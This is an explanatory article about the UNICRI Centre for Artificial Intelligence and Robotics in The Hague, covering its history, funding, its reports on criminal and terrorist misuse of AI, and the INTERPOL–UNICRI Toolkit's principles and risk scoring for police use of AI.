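# The UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague

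## What is the Centre, and who runs and pays for it?

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics is a United Nations office in The Hague. Its staff study how criminals and terrorists could use AI, and they advise police forces, courts and prison services that want to use it. The Centre belongs to the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a research and training body in Turin, Italy. Irakli Beridze, who started UNICRI's work on AI in the mid-2010s, heads the Centre. The Centre's main guide for police is the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, which it wrote with INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate. The Centre also runs AI for Safer Children, which trains investigators of online child abuse.

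### An institute that can advise but not bind

UNICRI began as a fund for work on "social defence", the term then used for preventing crime and dealing with offenders. In a resolution of 30 July 1965, the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) asked the Secretary-General to open a trust account for this work. The UN Social Defence Research Institute opened in Rome under that resolution three years later. ECOSOC gave the institute its present name and rules in a resolution of 24 May 1989, the *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989), which also mentions both earlier steps.

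According to NL Host Nation's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, a Dutch government page, UNICRI's mandate is to assist governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations in making and carrying out crime and justice policy. Because its role is to assist, UNICRI can do research, train officials and recommend rules, but states can ignore its advice. The Centre has no treaty like the one that allows the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also in The Hague, to send inspectors into countries that have joined it.

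A Board of Trustees governs UNICRI. Seven members serve in a personal capacity for up to two five-year terms, and four more sit because of the offices they hold. According to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, the Board approves the work programme and the budget proposal, evaluates the institute's work, and reports to ECOSOC through the UN's Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice. UNICRI calls itself autonomous because of this arrangement, though it also bases its activities on the Commission's priorities. Its programme for 2023–2026 has five priorities, and the Centre's work fits most clearly under the one on responsible use of new technologies against crime and exploitation.

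Leif Villadsen, UNICRI's acting director, told ECOSOC that the institute had published more than 30 reports and trained almost 6,000 practitioners in 112 activities over two years (*Briefing by the Acting Director*, 2025). These figures cover the whole institute, not just the Centre, and don't measure what effect the work had.

### Programme, agreement, launch

Accounts of the Centre's founding disagree because several different events could pass for its beginning.

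UNICRI's AI programme began before the Centre, in 2015 according to UNICRI's early page about the Centre. IISD (2017), a news service on UN development work, gives 2014, as does HSD Foundation's *UNICRI Establishes the first United Nations Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017), from a security network in The Hague. The later year fits the record better because UNICRI still called the programme "new" in October 2015, when it held its first public event. Preparations may well have started in 2014.

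UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, announced during the General Assembly session on 29 September 2016 that the institute was opening a centre in The Hague. The Centre gained its legal footing there on 7 September 2017, when Smith and the Dutch ambassador to the international organisations, Johan van der Werff, signed a host country agreement. UNICRI says on its current page about the Centre, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, that the Centre "opened" that month. The formal launch took place at the Peace Palace on 10 July 2019, where UNICRI told guests about work the Centre had been doing since 2017 (UNICRI, 2019).

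### From existential risk to police work

The first event took place at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015. Georgia's mission to the UN and UNICRI had called the meeting to discuss national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and much of it did not concern AI. UNICRI already had a large EU-funded CBRN programme involving more than 50 countries, and Georgia had been the first to adopt a national plan with its help. The meeting drew 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

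Attached to it was a briefing on AI by two of the best-known voices on long-term risk. One was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The other was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, wrote that the organisers had invited the pair to talk about "how to avoid AI risk". Bostrom spoke about existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. The really big ones, he told the delegates, are all of human making, and most of the plausible threats come from technologies that do not exist yet, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). Gizmodo reported that the discussion took in artificial superintelligence, meaning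 AI far more capable than people. (It also gave the date as 14 October, which is the day Tegmark posted his note.)

UNICRI's worry was more modest than Bostrom's, which was about what AI itself might become. In *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), the institute wrote that AI and robots would appeal to terrorists who wanted to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, above all because an autonomous vehicle could be a new way to deliver them.

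The events that followed were closer to UNICRI's concern. Beridze took the subject to the OPCW in November 2015 and November 2016, both times around the annual conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention's member states. UNICRI ran a course for journalists in March 2016 at Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, and a workshop for media and security professionals in February 2017 at the University of Cambridge. Landon Downs of 1QBit, a Canadian quantum-computing software company, spoke at a second General Assembly event in October 2016.

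Long-term risk had a small place in the early programme, and it came in largely with the invited speakers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, the slides from the second OPCW talk (Beridze, 2016), one slide is titled "An Existential Risk?". The rest deal with more immediate matters, such as the spread of military drones since 2003 and a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015. Beridze also suggested that robots could inspect contaminated sites for the OPCW, and that AI could help farmers find markets or predict outbreaks of disease.

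By 2018 the Centre's work had turned to policing. In July of that year, the Centre and INTERPOL held what Beridze called the first global meeting on AI and robotics for law enforcement. Companies showed tools for virtual autopsies and for tracing stolen vehicles from images, and participants discussed how faked video could be used for fraud and undermine video evidence in court. A report on AI for law enforcement followed in March 2019. In April, UNICRI, INTERPOL and the missions of Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates held a meeting at UN headquarters on crime, terrorism and security (UNICRI, *High-Level Event*, 2019). Of ten items UNICRI lists from July 2018 to July 2019, six have crime or policing in the title and none has long-term AI risk.

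The Centre's current priorities include the malicious use of AI by criminals and terrorists, deepfakes, facial recognition, cyberattacks, and the use of AI in courts and prisons. Robotics is not among them, though it remains in the Centre's name.

UNICRI's mandate on crime is probably enough to explain the change. Other bodies were also taking up the wider field of AI. In June 2017 more than 20 UN agencies joined a summit in Geneva on AI for development, and a group of government experts was due to hold its first meeting on lethal autonomous weapons that November. IISD reported both alongside the Centre's founding. It was more unusual that UNICRI, a small institute for criminal justice, had earlier given Bostrom and Tegmark a hearing at the UN.

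### Irakli Beridze

Beridze worked on chemical weapons control before he moved to AI, which helps to explain why the OPCW was among the programme's first audiences. *Irakli Beridze, UNICRI*, a biography on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists a recognition connected with the OPCW's 2013 Nobel Peace Prize. It also credits him with starting one of the first UN programmes on AI, and names him as a member of the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council and the European Commission's expert group on AI. He was Senior Strategy and Policy Advisor at UNICRI in 2016 and head of the Centre by 2018.

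In 2017 he told the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf*, in remarks that Futurism's *UN* carried in English, that AI could cause instability if societies adapted too slowly. But in the same interview he ruled out campaigning for "a ban or a brake on technologies", and promised concrete projects and a network of experts rather than "a talking club".

In an interview a year later with Global Initiative (2018), a research network on organised crime, he said the UN should raise awareness of AI, especially in developing countries, and use it to advance the UN's development goals. He also thought the UN should identify the risks, "whether minimal or substantial in nature", and start a full discussion of them. He said that everything the Centre did had to comply with international human rights law, but acknowledged that countries understand privacy and security differently. He spoke warmly of the private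 sector and thought there could be little purposeful discussion without it.

This is a case for adoption under conditions, and it suits an office that needs to bring police forces, ministries and companies together. It also influences what the Centre publishes about itself. UNICRI writes that the Centre aims to "build trust and belief in AI and robotics as agents for positive change". That is an awkward aim for a research body, because its findings might in some cases justify less trust. On the same page, UNICRI also warns of biased algorithms, opaque decisions and violations of privacy. The page features AI-generated videos of Beridze, including one from 2024 in which he appears to speak all six official UN languages.

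### Who pays

UNICRI receives nothing from the regular UN budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues. UNICRI's *Partners and Donors* says that the institute is funded entirely by voluntary contributions and that these are "always insufficient" for the requests it gets. Donors include governments, international organisations, charities and foundations, which can give money, lend staff or take part directly in a project. UNICRI (2025) reported that ECOSOC had again appealed to member states to contribute.

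UNICRI spends little by UN standards. Secretary-General António Guterres's *Shifting Paradigms* (United Nations, 2025) compares six UN training and research institutes, using figures that appear to be for 2023. UNICRI spent about $11.9 million, while the United Nations University spent $117.8 million. Only the institute for social development spent less than UNICRI, at $2.4 million. The comparison does not list the Centre separately.

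The Centre's best-documented backers are the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and 1QBit. UNICRI thanked all three at the launch in 2019 but did not say how much they gave. 1QBit had become a "strategic partner" in July 2018, less than two years after Downs spoke at UNICRI's event in New York. Other funding is for particular projects. The European Union funds AI-POL, in which UNICRI and INTERPOL help police forces apply the Toolkit. Norwegian funds support AI4Citizens, a research project on AI crowd monitoring to which the Centre contributed studies of human rights and public trust. The United Arab Emirates co-hosted the April 2019 meeting, but that does not mean it funded the Centre.

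Having to find a donor for each project might affect which subjects the Centre chooses, because it is easier to study what donors already want. Guterres made the general point about the UN in the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026): "Funding choices shape institutional behaviour." Interior ministries and the European Union can use guidance on police AI. It is harder to think who would pay for a critical study of a donor's own police, or for a long inquiry into risks that no ministry is dealing with.

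Still, this does not prove that donors steered the Centre away from general AI risk. Its mandate also favoured other work, and the Board has to approve the work programme regardless of who pays for it. If donors do have an effect, it is probably that some projects are never proposed, which a list of publications would not show.

### The plan to move UNICRI into UNODC

UNICRI may not remain a separate institute. In March 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres began a reform programme called UN80, partly in response to falling contributions. In his September 2025 report he described the UN's research and training bodies as fragmented, overlapping and financially vulnerable. He proposed merging UNICRI into the Vienna-based UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the UN's main operational body on crime. He repeated the proposal on 26 May 2026, saying the merger would better connect work on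 crime prevention and criminal justice. He expected the decision on the research and training bodies to go to the responsible UN organs as planned. Member states make the final decision on such mergers, and Guterres admitted that progress on his structural proposals had been "arduous".

The first report said that research independence would be "fully respected", and the second said that UNICRI would join UNODC "while preserving" it. Guterres did not explain in either passage what this promise covers. It could mean that UNODC's managers may not alter a researcher's conclusions. It could also mean that UNICRI keeps its own Board, with the power to decide what the institute studies. The second meaning matters more for the Centre, because a larger agency could leave researchers' conclusions unaltered but commission different research.

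There is a reasonable case for the merger. UNICRI already works closely with UNODC and takes its priorities from the same UN commission, and a small institute without a core budget might be safer inside a larger one. But UNODC also has money troubles. In December 2025 it announced planned cuts of $130 million for 2026/27. Global Initiative attributed these to reduced American funding and to savings across the UN.

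On 3 September 2026 the General Assembly approved merging the UN System Staff College into the UN Institute for Training and Research under UN80, according to UN News' *General Assembly backs creation of new UN learning institute under UN80 reforms* (2026). The merger did not include UNICRI. UNICRI was still working under its own name at the end of that month, when it presented a study of world crime trends at the UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi, according to allAfrica (2026).

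Guterres did not mention The Hague when he wrote about UNICRI in May 2026. The 2017 host agreement is between the Netherlands and UNICRI, so a merger with UNODC would raise the questions of whether UNODC would take over the agreement and whether the Dutch government and the city would keep supporting an office run from Vienna.

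## What has the Centre found about criminal and terrorist misuse of AI?

The Centre has studied misuse of AI mainly in three reports written with partners, on cybercrime in 2020, terrorism in 2021 and child sexual abuse in 2024. Most of the misuse described in the first two was still hypothetical. For the 2020 report, the Centre and its partners found criminals advertising a few modest tools, but they searched for malicious software that used machine learning and found none. A year later, the Centre and its partner found no clear case of a terrorist group using AI. By 2024, police were finding AI-made images of child sexual abuse in their routine work, and reports of such images have risen steeply since.

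### Cybercrime: the 2020 report

*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* is a joint report by three researchers from the security company Trend Micro, two from UNICRI and two from the cybercrime centre of Europol, the EU's police agency. It draws on their organisations' knowledge and on a March 2020 workshop with cybercrime investigators, the International Criminal Court and Europol's outside advisers.

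*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between the two terms in its title. A malicious use is a criminal employing AI as a tool, for example to automate a cyberattack. A malicious abuse is an attack on someone else's AI system, such as hijacking a household's smart assistant or feeding false data to a company's model. The distinction matters for defence because anyone with a telephone can be the target of an AI-assisted fraud, but only the operator of an AI system can protect it from tampering.

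They also separated present misuse from future misuse, for which there was no evidence or literature yet. The distinction is blurry, because they counted academic research, proofs of concept and talk among criminals as "present", along with actual crimes. Much of the chapter describes what security researchers had built for conferences. IBM researchers, for example, had made a program that used a neural network to conceal whom it was meant to attack. The chapter calls such experiments "proof that criminals are already taking steps" to use AI more widely, but they only prove what researchers could do.

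The best evidence in the report is that two searches for malware that used machine learning found none. The researchers first wrote detection rules for three popular machine-learning toolkits and ran them over VirusTotal, a large online collection of suspicious files, counting only files that at least two antivirus engines had flagged. The only hits were a few false alarms. They then searched Trend Micro's own records for malware that connected to the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies, and again found none. They suggested that the cost or the risk of exposure may have put criminals off. The searches could have missed malware built with less familiar code, and the researchers admit that they could not prove there was none.

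The researchers found tools and services for sale on criminal forums. One seller rented out software that solved the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for about $54 a week. Others offered fake listeners to inflate the earnings of songs on streaming services. Forum users were also interested in cheats for online games, password-guessing programs and voice cloning. The researchers wrote that the number of such discussions was "not significant yet", and an advertisement doesn't show that a tool works or has harmed anyone.

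The scenarios for the future range from ordinary fraud to something close to science fiction. Some of the fraud scenarios look shrewd in hindsight. The report describes software that would hold the opening exchanges with scam victims so that the scammer could spend time only on the most gullible, emails in a chief executive's writing style, and phone calls in the cloned voice of a friend in trouble. It also suggests that GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI had released in June 2020, could be "the next deepfake" in its impact. (A deepfake is AI-made video, images or sound that convincingly imitates a real person.) Other scenarios involve traps for self-driving cars, hijacked delivery drones and rigged stock trading. One traffic scenario is based on the work of a performance artist who had fooled Google Maps into showing a jam. The report presents its scenarios as likely but mostly gives no dates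 or probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to judge now.

Their recommendations were general. *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (Riehle, 2021) says they wanted police and the security industry to use AI against crime, and more research to stimulate defensive technology. *Cybercriminals are leveraging AI for malicious use* (Williams, 2020) reports a warning that new screening technology would be needed against disinformation, extortion and attacks on AI data sets. This advice may well have been right, but it also suited the business of Trend Micro, which sells defensive technology.

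### Terrorism: the 2021 reports

The Centre next worked with the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), part of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, on *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a study funded by Saudi Arabia. It starts from the 2020 report. The authors relied mostly on published material, such as articles, official reports and news stories, and tested their conclusions at an online meeting of experts on 9 February 2021.

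They took their categories of threat from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and others, which had sorted threats into cyber, physical and political. The last of these works badly for terrorism, which usually has a political motive anyway. So the authors kept the cyber and physical categories and added three more:

- **Cyber:** better malware, ransomware and password guessing.
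- **Physical:** self-driving vehicles, drones with facial recognition and, most speculatively, biological weapons aimed at people with particular genes.
- **Financing:** fraud with faked voices, and automated trading in cryptocurrency.
- **Propaganda and disinformation:** deepfakes and other manipulated content.
- **Other tactics:** surveillance, false online identities and doctored passports.

At the February meeting they polled 27 people from governments, companies, universities and international organisations on how likely it was that terrorists would use AI maliciously. Twelve (44%) answered "very likely" and 15 (56%) "somewhat likely". The poll is weak support for a forecast because the organisers had invited these people to review a report on this danger, and those represented included Trend Micro and Europol, which had helped write the previous report. The published result also gives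 no time frame, and "use" could mean anything from a faked photograph to a swarm of drones.

The poll was nevertheless still being reported in 2025. Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, presented *Algorithms and Terrorism* as a new report from May of that year, though there seems to have been no new edition. The "very likely" in the headline matches the answer that the smaller group had given four years earlier.

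The Centre found "no clear evidence" that terrorist organisations had used AI directly, for instance to improve an attack. It did not count incidental use, such as a phone's autocorrect. It also cited UN sanctions monitors, who judged that neither ISIL nor Al-Qaida had made significant progress with new technology in late 2020.

The Centre instead found signs of terrorist interest in AI. A video from 2016 appeared to show ISIL testing a remote-controlled car with dummies inside. In 2018 British prosecutors said that two ISIL supporters had planned to use a driverless car in an attack. In March 2020 a supporter circulated a video about facial recognition, but its message was that the police could use the technology to identify people who covered their faces. The video suggests fear of AI at least as much as a wish to use it.

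Much of the remaining evidence concerns drones. ISIL began arming them in about 2016, and what may have been its first such attack killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. The authors treat drones as an "AI-related technology" because a drone can have some autonomy. But they report that terrorists' drones depended heavily on human control, so these attacks provide little evidence about the misuse of AI.

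The report discusses terrorist use of AI at length, although it had not yet happened, because it argues that terrorists adapt to new technology. The attackers in Mumbai in 2008 used satellite navigation and mobile phones when that was still new, and the gunman in Christchurch in 2019 broadcast his attack live on Facebook. AI tools were becoming cheaper and easier to use, and even a failed attack can spread fear. But the report also notes that terrorist groups tend to avoid risk and prefer guns and bombs, while lone attackers use knives and cars. Its list of possible uses of AI isn't meant to show how likely any of them is. The list is a reasonable aid to planning, but it doesn't show whether a ministry should spend its money on AI threats or on more familiar ones. The report closes with recommendations for counter-terrorism agencies, policymakers, industry and universities, and with proposals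 for training.

UNICRI and UNCCT also wrote a companion report, *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence*, for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South Asia and South-East Asia. According to the French AI news site ActuIA, one chapter covers the difficulties these agencies should expect, including human rights, the governance of AI and whether courts will admit its results. The report recommends that agencies recognise the limits of AI, respect human rights, protect civil society and build in technical safeguards. It also calls for a regional approach and more knowledge of ethical AI.

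These limits are only advice, but they address a problem that *Algorithms and Terrorism* deliberately leaves out. UNICRI and UNCCT define malicious use by its intent, so the definition excludes a police system that discriminates because of biased data, though they acknowledge the danger. They also say that authorities, unlike terrorists, have to weigh civil liberties before they use AI.

### Child sexual abuse: the 2024 report

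The third report, Bracket Foundation and Value for Good's *Generative AI*, covers a crime that was already happening. Bracket Foundation is the charitable arm of an investment firm, and Value for Good is a Berlin consultancy whose staff ran the surveys and interviews. The Centre's role is less clear. According to the report's opening note, the other two prepared it "in cooperation with" the Centre, but UNICRI's *Generative AI* (2024), the web page announcing the report, presents all three as its producers. They launched it in New York in September 2024.

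Value for Good interviewed 17 experts and, in April and May 2024, surveyed 107 police officers in 28 countries. A second survey reached 103 parents, teachers and health workers in 15 countries. The authors do not claim that either survey sample is representative.

More than half of the officers had come across AI-generated abuse material, including fake nudes made from ordinary photographs with "nudify" apps, which teenagers have used on their classmates. About 70% found it difficult to tell AI-generated material from other material, and 79% said they lacked the training to do so. Police need to make this distinction to know whether a real child is in danger. Some people in the field fear that synthetic images will draw investigators away from children who could be rescued, and the researchers found no tool that could reliably tell synthetic images from real ones.

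The report compares four countries. Nigerian officers, for example, mostly saw financial crimes such as blackmail, while Portuguese officers mostly saw nudify apps. The Portuguese officers also said AI-generated material was easy to recognise, though the report raises the possibility that some of them hadn't noticed the better fakes. Such comparisons may be based on only a few answers, since there were on average fewer than four respondents per country.

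Parents and teachers knew much less. Only 20% were at least somewhat familiar with AI-generated abuse material, and 54% had never heard of nudify apps.

Some of the report's most striking numbers are much less reliable than the surveys. The statement that American police find AI-generated material in about half of their seizures comes from an interview with one forensic examiner in Phoenix. He also said that, as of March 2024, his office had not had a case that concerned only AI-generated material. The estimate that at least one child in every British school has a nudify app comes from an interview with one British police supervisor. The report also gives a figure of 26.7 million cases of "sextortion", blackmail with sexual images, in the United States in 2023. That can hardly be right, because the same page states that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing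 house for reports of online child abuse, received 812 sextortion reports a week, or about 42,000 a year.

The report gives a stronger explanation of why synthetic images are not a victimless crime. Developers had trained image generators on pictures of real children, and researchers at Stanford had found more than 3,000 entries suspected to be abuse material in one widely used data set. Offenders alter innocent photographs of children they know, make new images of people whose abuse is already on record, and make adults look like children. Each of these practices can hurt real people, who sometimes never find out.

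About 18% of countries had a specific law on AI-generated child abuse material or were passing one. British prosecutors could already use a law that covers any indecent image that looks like a photograph of a child. Japan's law covered computer-made images only if they were intentionally made to resemble a real child.

Bracket Foundation and Value for Good ask governments to outlaw the material explicitly and to hold AI developers responsible for its creation and service providers for hosting it. They say developers should examine their training data and stop their models from producing such images, and platforms should stop recommending explicit content. They want police to share what they learn across borders and use tools whose results they can explain in court, and they advise parents to think again before posting pictures of their children. The demands on companies are tougher than anything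 in Beridze's early interviews, where he spoke warmly of the private sector, but the report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the UN.

### How the forecasts have held up

There seems to have been no comparable report since. None of the five titles that UNICRI lists as its latest publications mentions criminal or terrorist use of AI, and the only one that mentions AI is about public trust in police use of it. The closest follow-up is a January 2026 article in UNICRI's magazine (Aoukar, Maddox and Apple, 2026, in *Generative AI*). Yalda Aoukar is president of Bracket Foundation and the other two work for Value for Good, so the article is an update by the people behind the 2024 report rather than an outside check on it.

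The 2024 report relayed NCMEC's forecast of a "stark increase" in reports of AI-generated abuse images, from 4,700 verified cases in 2023, and the forecast has come true. Aoukar and colleagues give a figure of 67,000 reports for 2024, about fourteen times as many. Part of the rise is probably due to better reporting, since NCMEC began to count such cases only in 2023, when very few AI companies had registered to report them. The 2024 cases were still only roughly 0.2% of the 29.2 million incidents reported that year.

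Police operations are also consistent with the forecast. In February 2025 Europol announced an operation against a network that made and distributed AI-generated abuse material. Authorities had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 people and searched 33 houses. Aoukar and colleagues also describe the conviction of a child psychiatrist in North Carolina who had altered old photographs of former classmates, but a court sentenced him in November 2023, before the forecast. According to the news agency IPS (2026), the UN children's agency UNICEF said in February 2026 that people were using AI to turn pictures of millions of children into sexual content. The same story repeats the jump from 4,700 to 67,000 and attributes the figures to a research institute called Childlight, but they are almost certainly NCMEC's and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

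The 2024 report suggested that AI-generated images might lead some viewers to abuse children in person, but said it was too early to confirm this. A rise in the number of images would not show whether viewers go on to commit such abuse.

Deepfake fraud is also no longer hypothetical. In early 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. This is similar to the impersonation of executives described in the 2020 report, though the report described it happening by email. It is much harder to say how common such fraud is, because people cheated over the telephone may never learn whether the voice was synthetic.

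The physical scenarios in the 2020 report have proved the least accurate. The report said it was "safe to assume" that criminals would soon have tiny explosive drones that recognise faces. Six years later, there seems to be no public record of a criminal attack with such a drone, or of criminals setting the traps for self-driving cars that the report described.

The 2021 finding on terrorism now needs qualification. Supporters of ISIL circulated AI-generated news bulletins in 2024. In June 2025, American authorities said that the man who had bombed a fertility clinic in California the month before had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both cases involve ordinary consumer tools and do not much resemble the more elaborate scenarios in *Algorithms and Terrorism*, though they fit its remark that lone attackers use whatever is readily available. The public record does not show whether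 the bulletins recruited anyone or whether the bomber would have managed without the chatbot. Research has also been thin. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism*, a systematic literature review, describes a "noticeable knowledge gap" about how terrorists use AI in their operations.

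## How does the Toolkit tell police to choose and use AI?

The Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement is a set of guides and questionnaires that police forces use to check whether they are ready for AI, whether they need a particular system, and what harm that system could do. Each force does its own scoring, and its managers decide whether to go ahead. INTERPOL and UNICRI advise forces to redesign or give up the riskiest systems, but they have no power to stop a force that buys one anyway.

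### How the Toolkit came about

The Toolkit grew out of INTERPOL and the Centre's joint 2019 report and the meetings they began in July 2018. According to INTERPOL (2022), participants at the second meeting, in July 2019, heard a proposal for a practical toolkit.

INTERPOL and UNICRI launched their second joint report, *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, in May 2020 at an online meeting about policing in the COVID-19 pandemic. UNICRI wrote that AI was becoming more attractive to police forces because officers were falling ill, but that its use still had to respect rights and the rule of law. In the report, the two organizations warned that police who failed to deal with the legal problems of AI could infringe privacy and equality and undermine the presumption of innocence.

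Experts from police forces, universities and companies began advising on the Toolkit in November 2020. The group met online three times in 2021, and INTERPOL and UNICRI held a separate session on human rights that November. The European Union helped pay for the work. UNICRI (2023) announced the Toolkit's release on 8 June 2023.

INTERPOL and UNICRI released a revised version of the Toolkit in March 2024. They added recommendations on governance, fuller advice on writing an AI strategy, and material on recent legal and technical changes, according to INTERPOL's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024). They also added examples of what each question means and how serious a problem might be. The examples should help with scoring, since two officers could easily disagree about whether a harm is "moderate" or "severe".

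### What the seven documents are for

INTERPOL and UNICRI wrote the *Technical Reference Book* and the *Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) as background reading. Their *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) sets the standards, and the other four documents help a police force apply them. A separate user guide explains how to find the right document.

Police chiefs are the main readers of the *Organizational Roadmap* (2024), which covers a force's culture, staff and procedures. It recommends a committee to oversee AI, which may consist of outside experts in law, ethics and public engagement. It also warns chiefs to expect resistance from their own officers. When forces introduced body-worn cameras, many officers refused to switch them on because they thought the cameras were only there to catch officers doing something wrong. The *Roadmap* also advises chiefs to be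 ready to withdraw an AI system if the law changes, the public objects or the system performs badly. After reading it, chiefs can score their force with the *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024).

Each project team uses the *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024), which covers every stage from planning, through purchase or development, to use and monitoring. Before choosing a system, the team has to describe the problem, list the people the system could affect, and ask whether a simpler or less risky method would do. It also considers how someone might misuse the system. If possible, staff who did not write the answers then judge whether the project satisfies each principle. A manager ticks "proceed" or "do not proceed", or names the principles that need more work. INTERPOL and UNICRI tell forces to end a project that turns out not to work, even if they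 have already spent money on it.

The team also fills in the *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) and copies the results into the workbook. The force still has to carry out a separate human rights impact assessment. A factsheet from INTERPOL and UNICRI (2023), issued four months before the release, had listed an "Impact Assessment Tool" instead of the questionnaire.

### The five principles

"Responsible AI innovation" means developing, buying and using AI in line with five core principles. Each has more specific requirements under it.

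| Core principle | Meaning | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obeying the law and respecting human rights | Legitimacy, necessity and proportionality |
| Minimization of harm | Preventing or reducing harm to people, society and the environment | Robustness and safety; accuracy; human and environmental well-being; efficiency |
| Human autonomy | Protecting people's ability to govern themselves | Human control and oversight; human agency; privacy; transparency and explainability |
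| Fairness | Treating people justly and without discrimination | Equality and non-discrimination; protection of vulnerable groups; diversity and accessibility; contestability and redress |
| Good governance | Having policies and structures that make the other principles work | Traceability and auditability; accountability |

A system is explainable if people can understand why it produced a result. Contestability means they can challenge a decision based on that result, and redress means they can seek a remedy if it has harmed them unjustly.

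INTERPOL and UNICRI put lawfulness first. They show how to test it using the example of software that searches confiscated devices for messages about child abuse. The police force first works out whose rights the search would affect, including those of victims and anyone else who wrote to the suspect. It then looks for a basis in law and a legitimate goal. Protecting children would be a legitimate goal, but trying out the software in the field would not. Next, the force asks whether the search is necessary and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same thing. Finally, it weighs the likely benefit against the damage to privacy. The Toolkit comes closest to a veto when it says that a force should not buy the software if the law gives no clear basis for it.

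The other principles leave more room for judgement. INTERPOL and UNICRI chose "minimization of harm" over "do no harm" because they think some harm can be justified. They say systems that act without human supervision are "generally not recommended", which allows exceptions.

The Toolkit uses facial recognition to explain accuracy. Developers set a threshold for how sure the software must be before it reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more real ones. Some systems are more than 99% accurate with good pictures but less than 80% accurate with poor ones. A police force needs to know how a product performs on images like its own, because the accuracy figure in a sales brochure may come from much better ones.

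Facial recognition has a separate guide, *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition*. The World Economic Forum, INTERPOL, the Centre and the Dutch police published it in 2021 and revised it in 2022 after police forces had tested it. It covers investigations in which officers compare a picture of an unknown person with a database. Like the Toolkit, it combines principles with a self-assessment questionnaire. It treats a match as a lead for a trained examiner to check, and the *Organizational Roadmap* also recommends that trained facial examiners operate facial recognition systems.

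### How a force scores its readiness

The readiness questionnaire contains 57 statements, such as "We are familiar with the risks of AI systems in general". Senior staff score each from 0 (untrue or don't know) to 4 (very true). They add up the points separately for culture (at most 72), people and expertise (84) and processes (72), and each total corresponds to a level from 1 to 5. At least two people should complete the questionnaire, and the force keeps the lowest result. This is a sensible precaution against inflated scores, although everyone who completes the questionnaire works for the force.

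A force at Level 1 has little experience of AI. INTERPOL and UNICRI advise it to examine its needs, write a strategy, set up oversight and train its staff. A force at Level 3 is formalizing its procedures as it introduces AI. A force at Level 5 uses AI in many of its main activities and has strong safeguards, but INTERPOL and UNICRI still advise it to keep checking its systems and to share what it has learned.

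The levels measure both how careful a force is and how much AI it uses. INTERPOL and UNICRI describe a typical Level 4 force as one that has moved on to complex tasks "such as surveillance and facial recognition". A force that had studied facial recognition thoroughly and decided against it would not fit this description. It could also lose points on the statement that it invests in developing, acquiring and using AI. The scale therefore gives chiefs who want a high score a small reason to adopt more AI. The questionnaire gives advice for each level but sets no minimum level for any kind of AI, so a low score does not bar a force from buying a system.

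### How a force scores the risk of a system

The *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* has 24 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks how likely a problem is, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The other asks how bad its effect on people would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic). Multiplying the two numbers gives the risk score:

risk = likelihood × impact

Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. (Each score is the product of two whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it can't be 7, 13 or 14.) Of the 24 pairs of questions, one is about lawfulness, six are about harm, eight about human autonomy and nine about fairness. None is directly about good governance, which INTERPOL and UNICRI treat as affecting the other scores. The team does not combine the results, so a good score on cost cannot offset a bad one on discrimination.

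A high risk calls for "immediate attention and robust mitigation strategies", and an extreme risk calls for urgent action, which can include redesigning or discontinuing the system. The force can also bring in an outside auditor. The team fills in the questionnaire again after making changes, and from time to time while the system is in use.

INTERPOL and UNICRI want forces to bring every medium, high or extreme risk down to low, and to accept only low risks. This is much stricter than it sounds, because only five of the 25 possible combinations of likelihood and impact count as low. A "severe" harm has an impact score of 4, so it remains a medium risk even when it is very unlikely. Wrongful arrest could well be a severe harm, so a force that followed the instructions might have to reject any system that could contribute to one, unless the force could make the consequences less serious. INTERPOL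 and UNICRI probably did not intend this, given how much they write about using such systems well. The rule also gives a team that wants its system approved an incentive to call the harm "moderate" or "limited".

### An example: monitoring crowds

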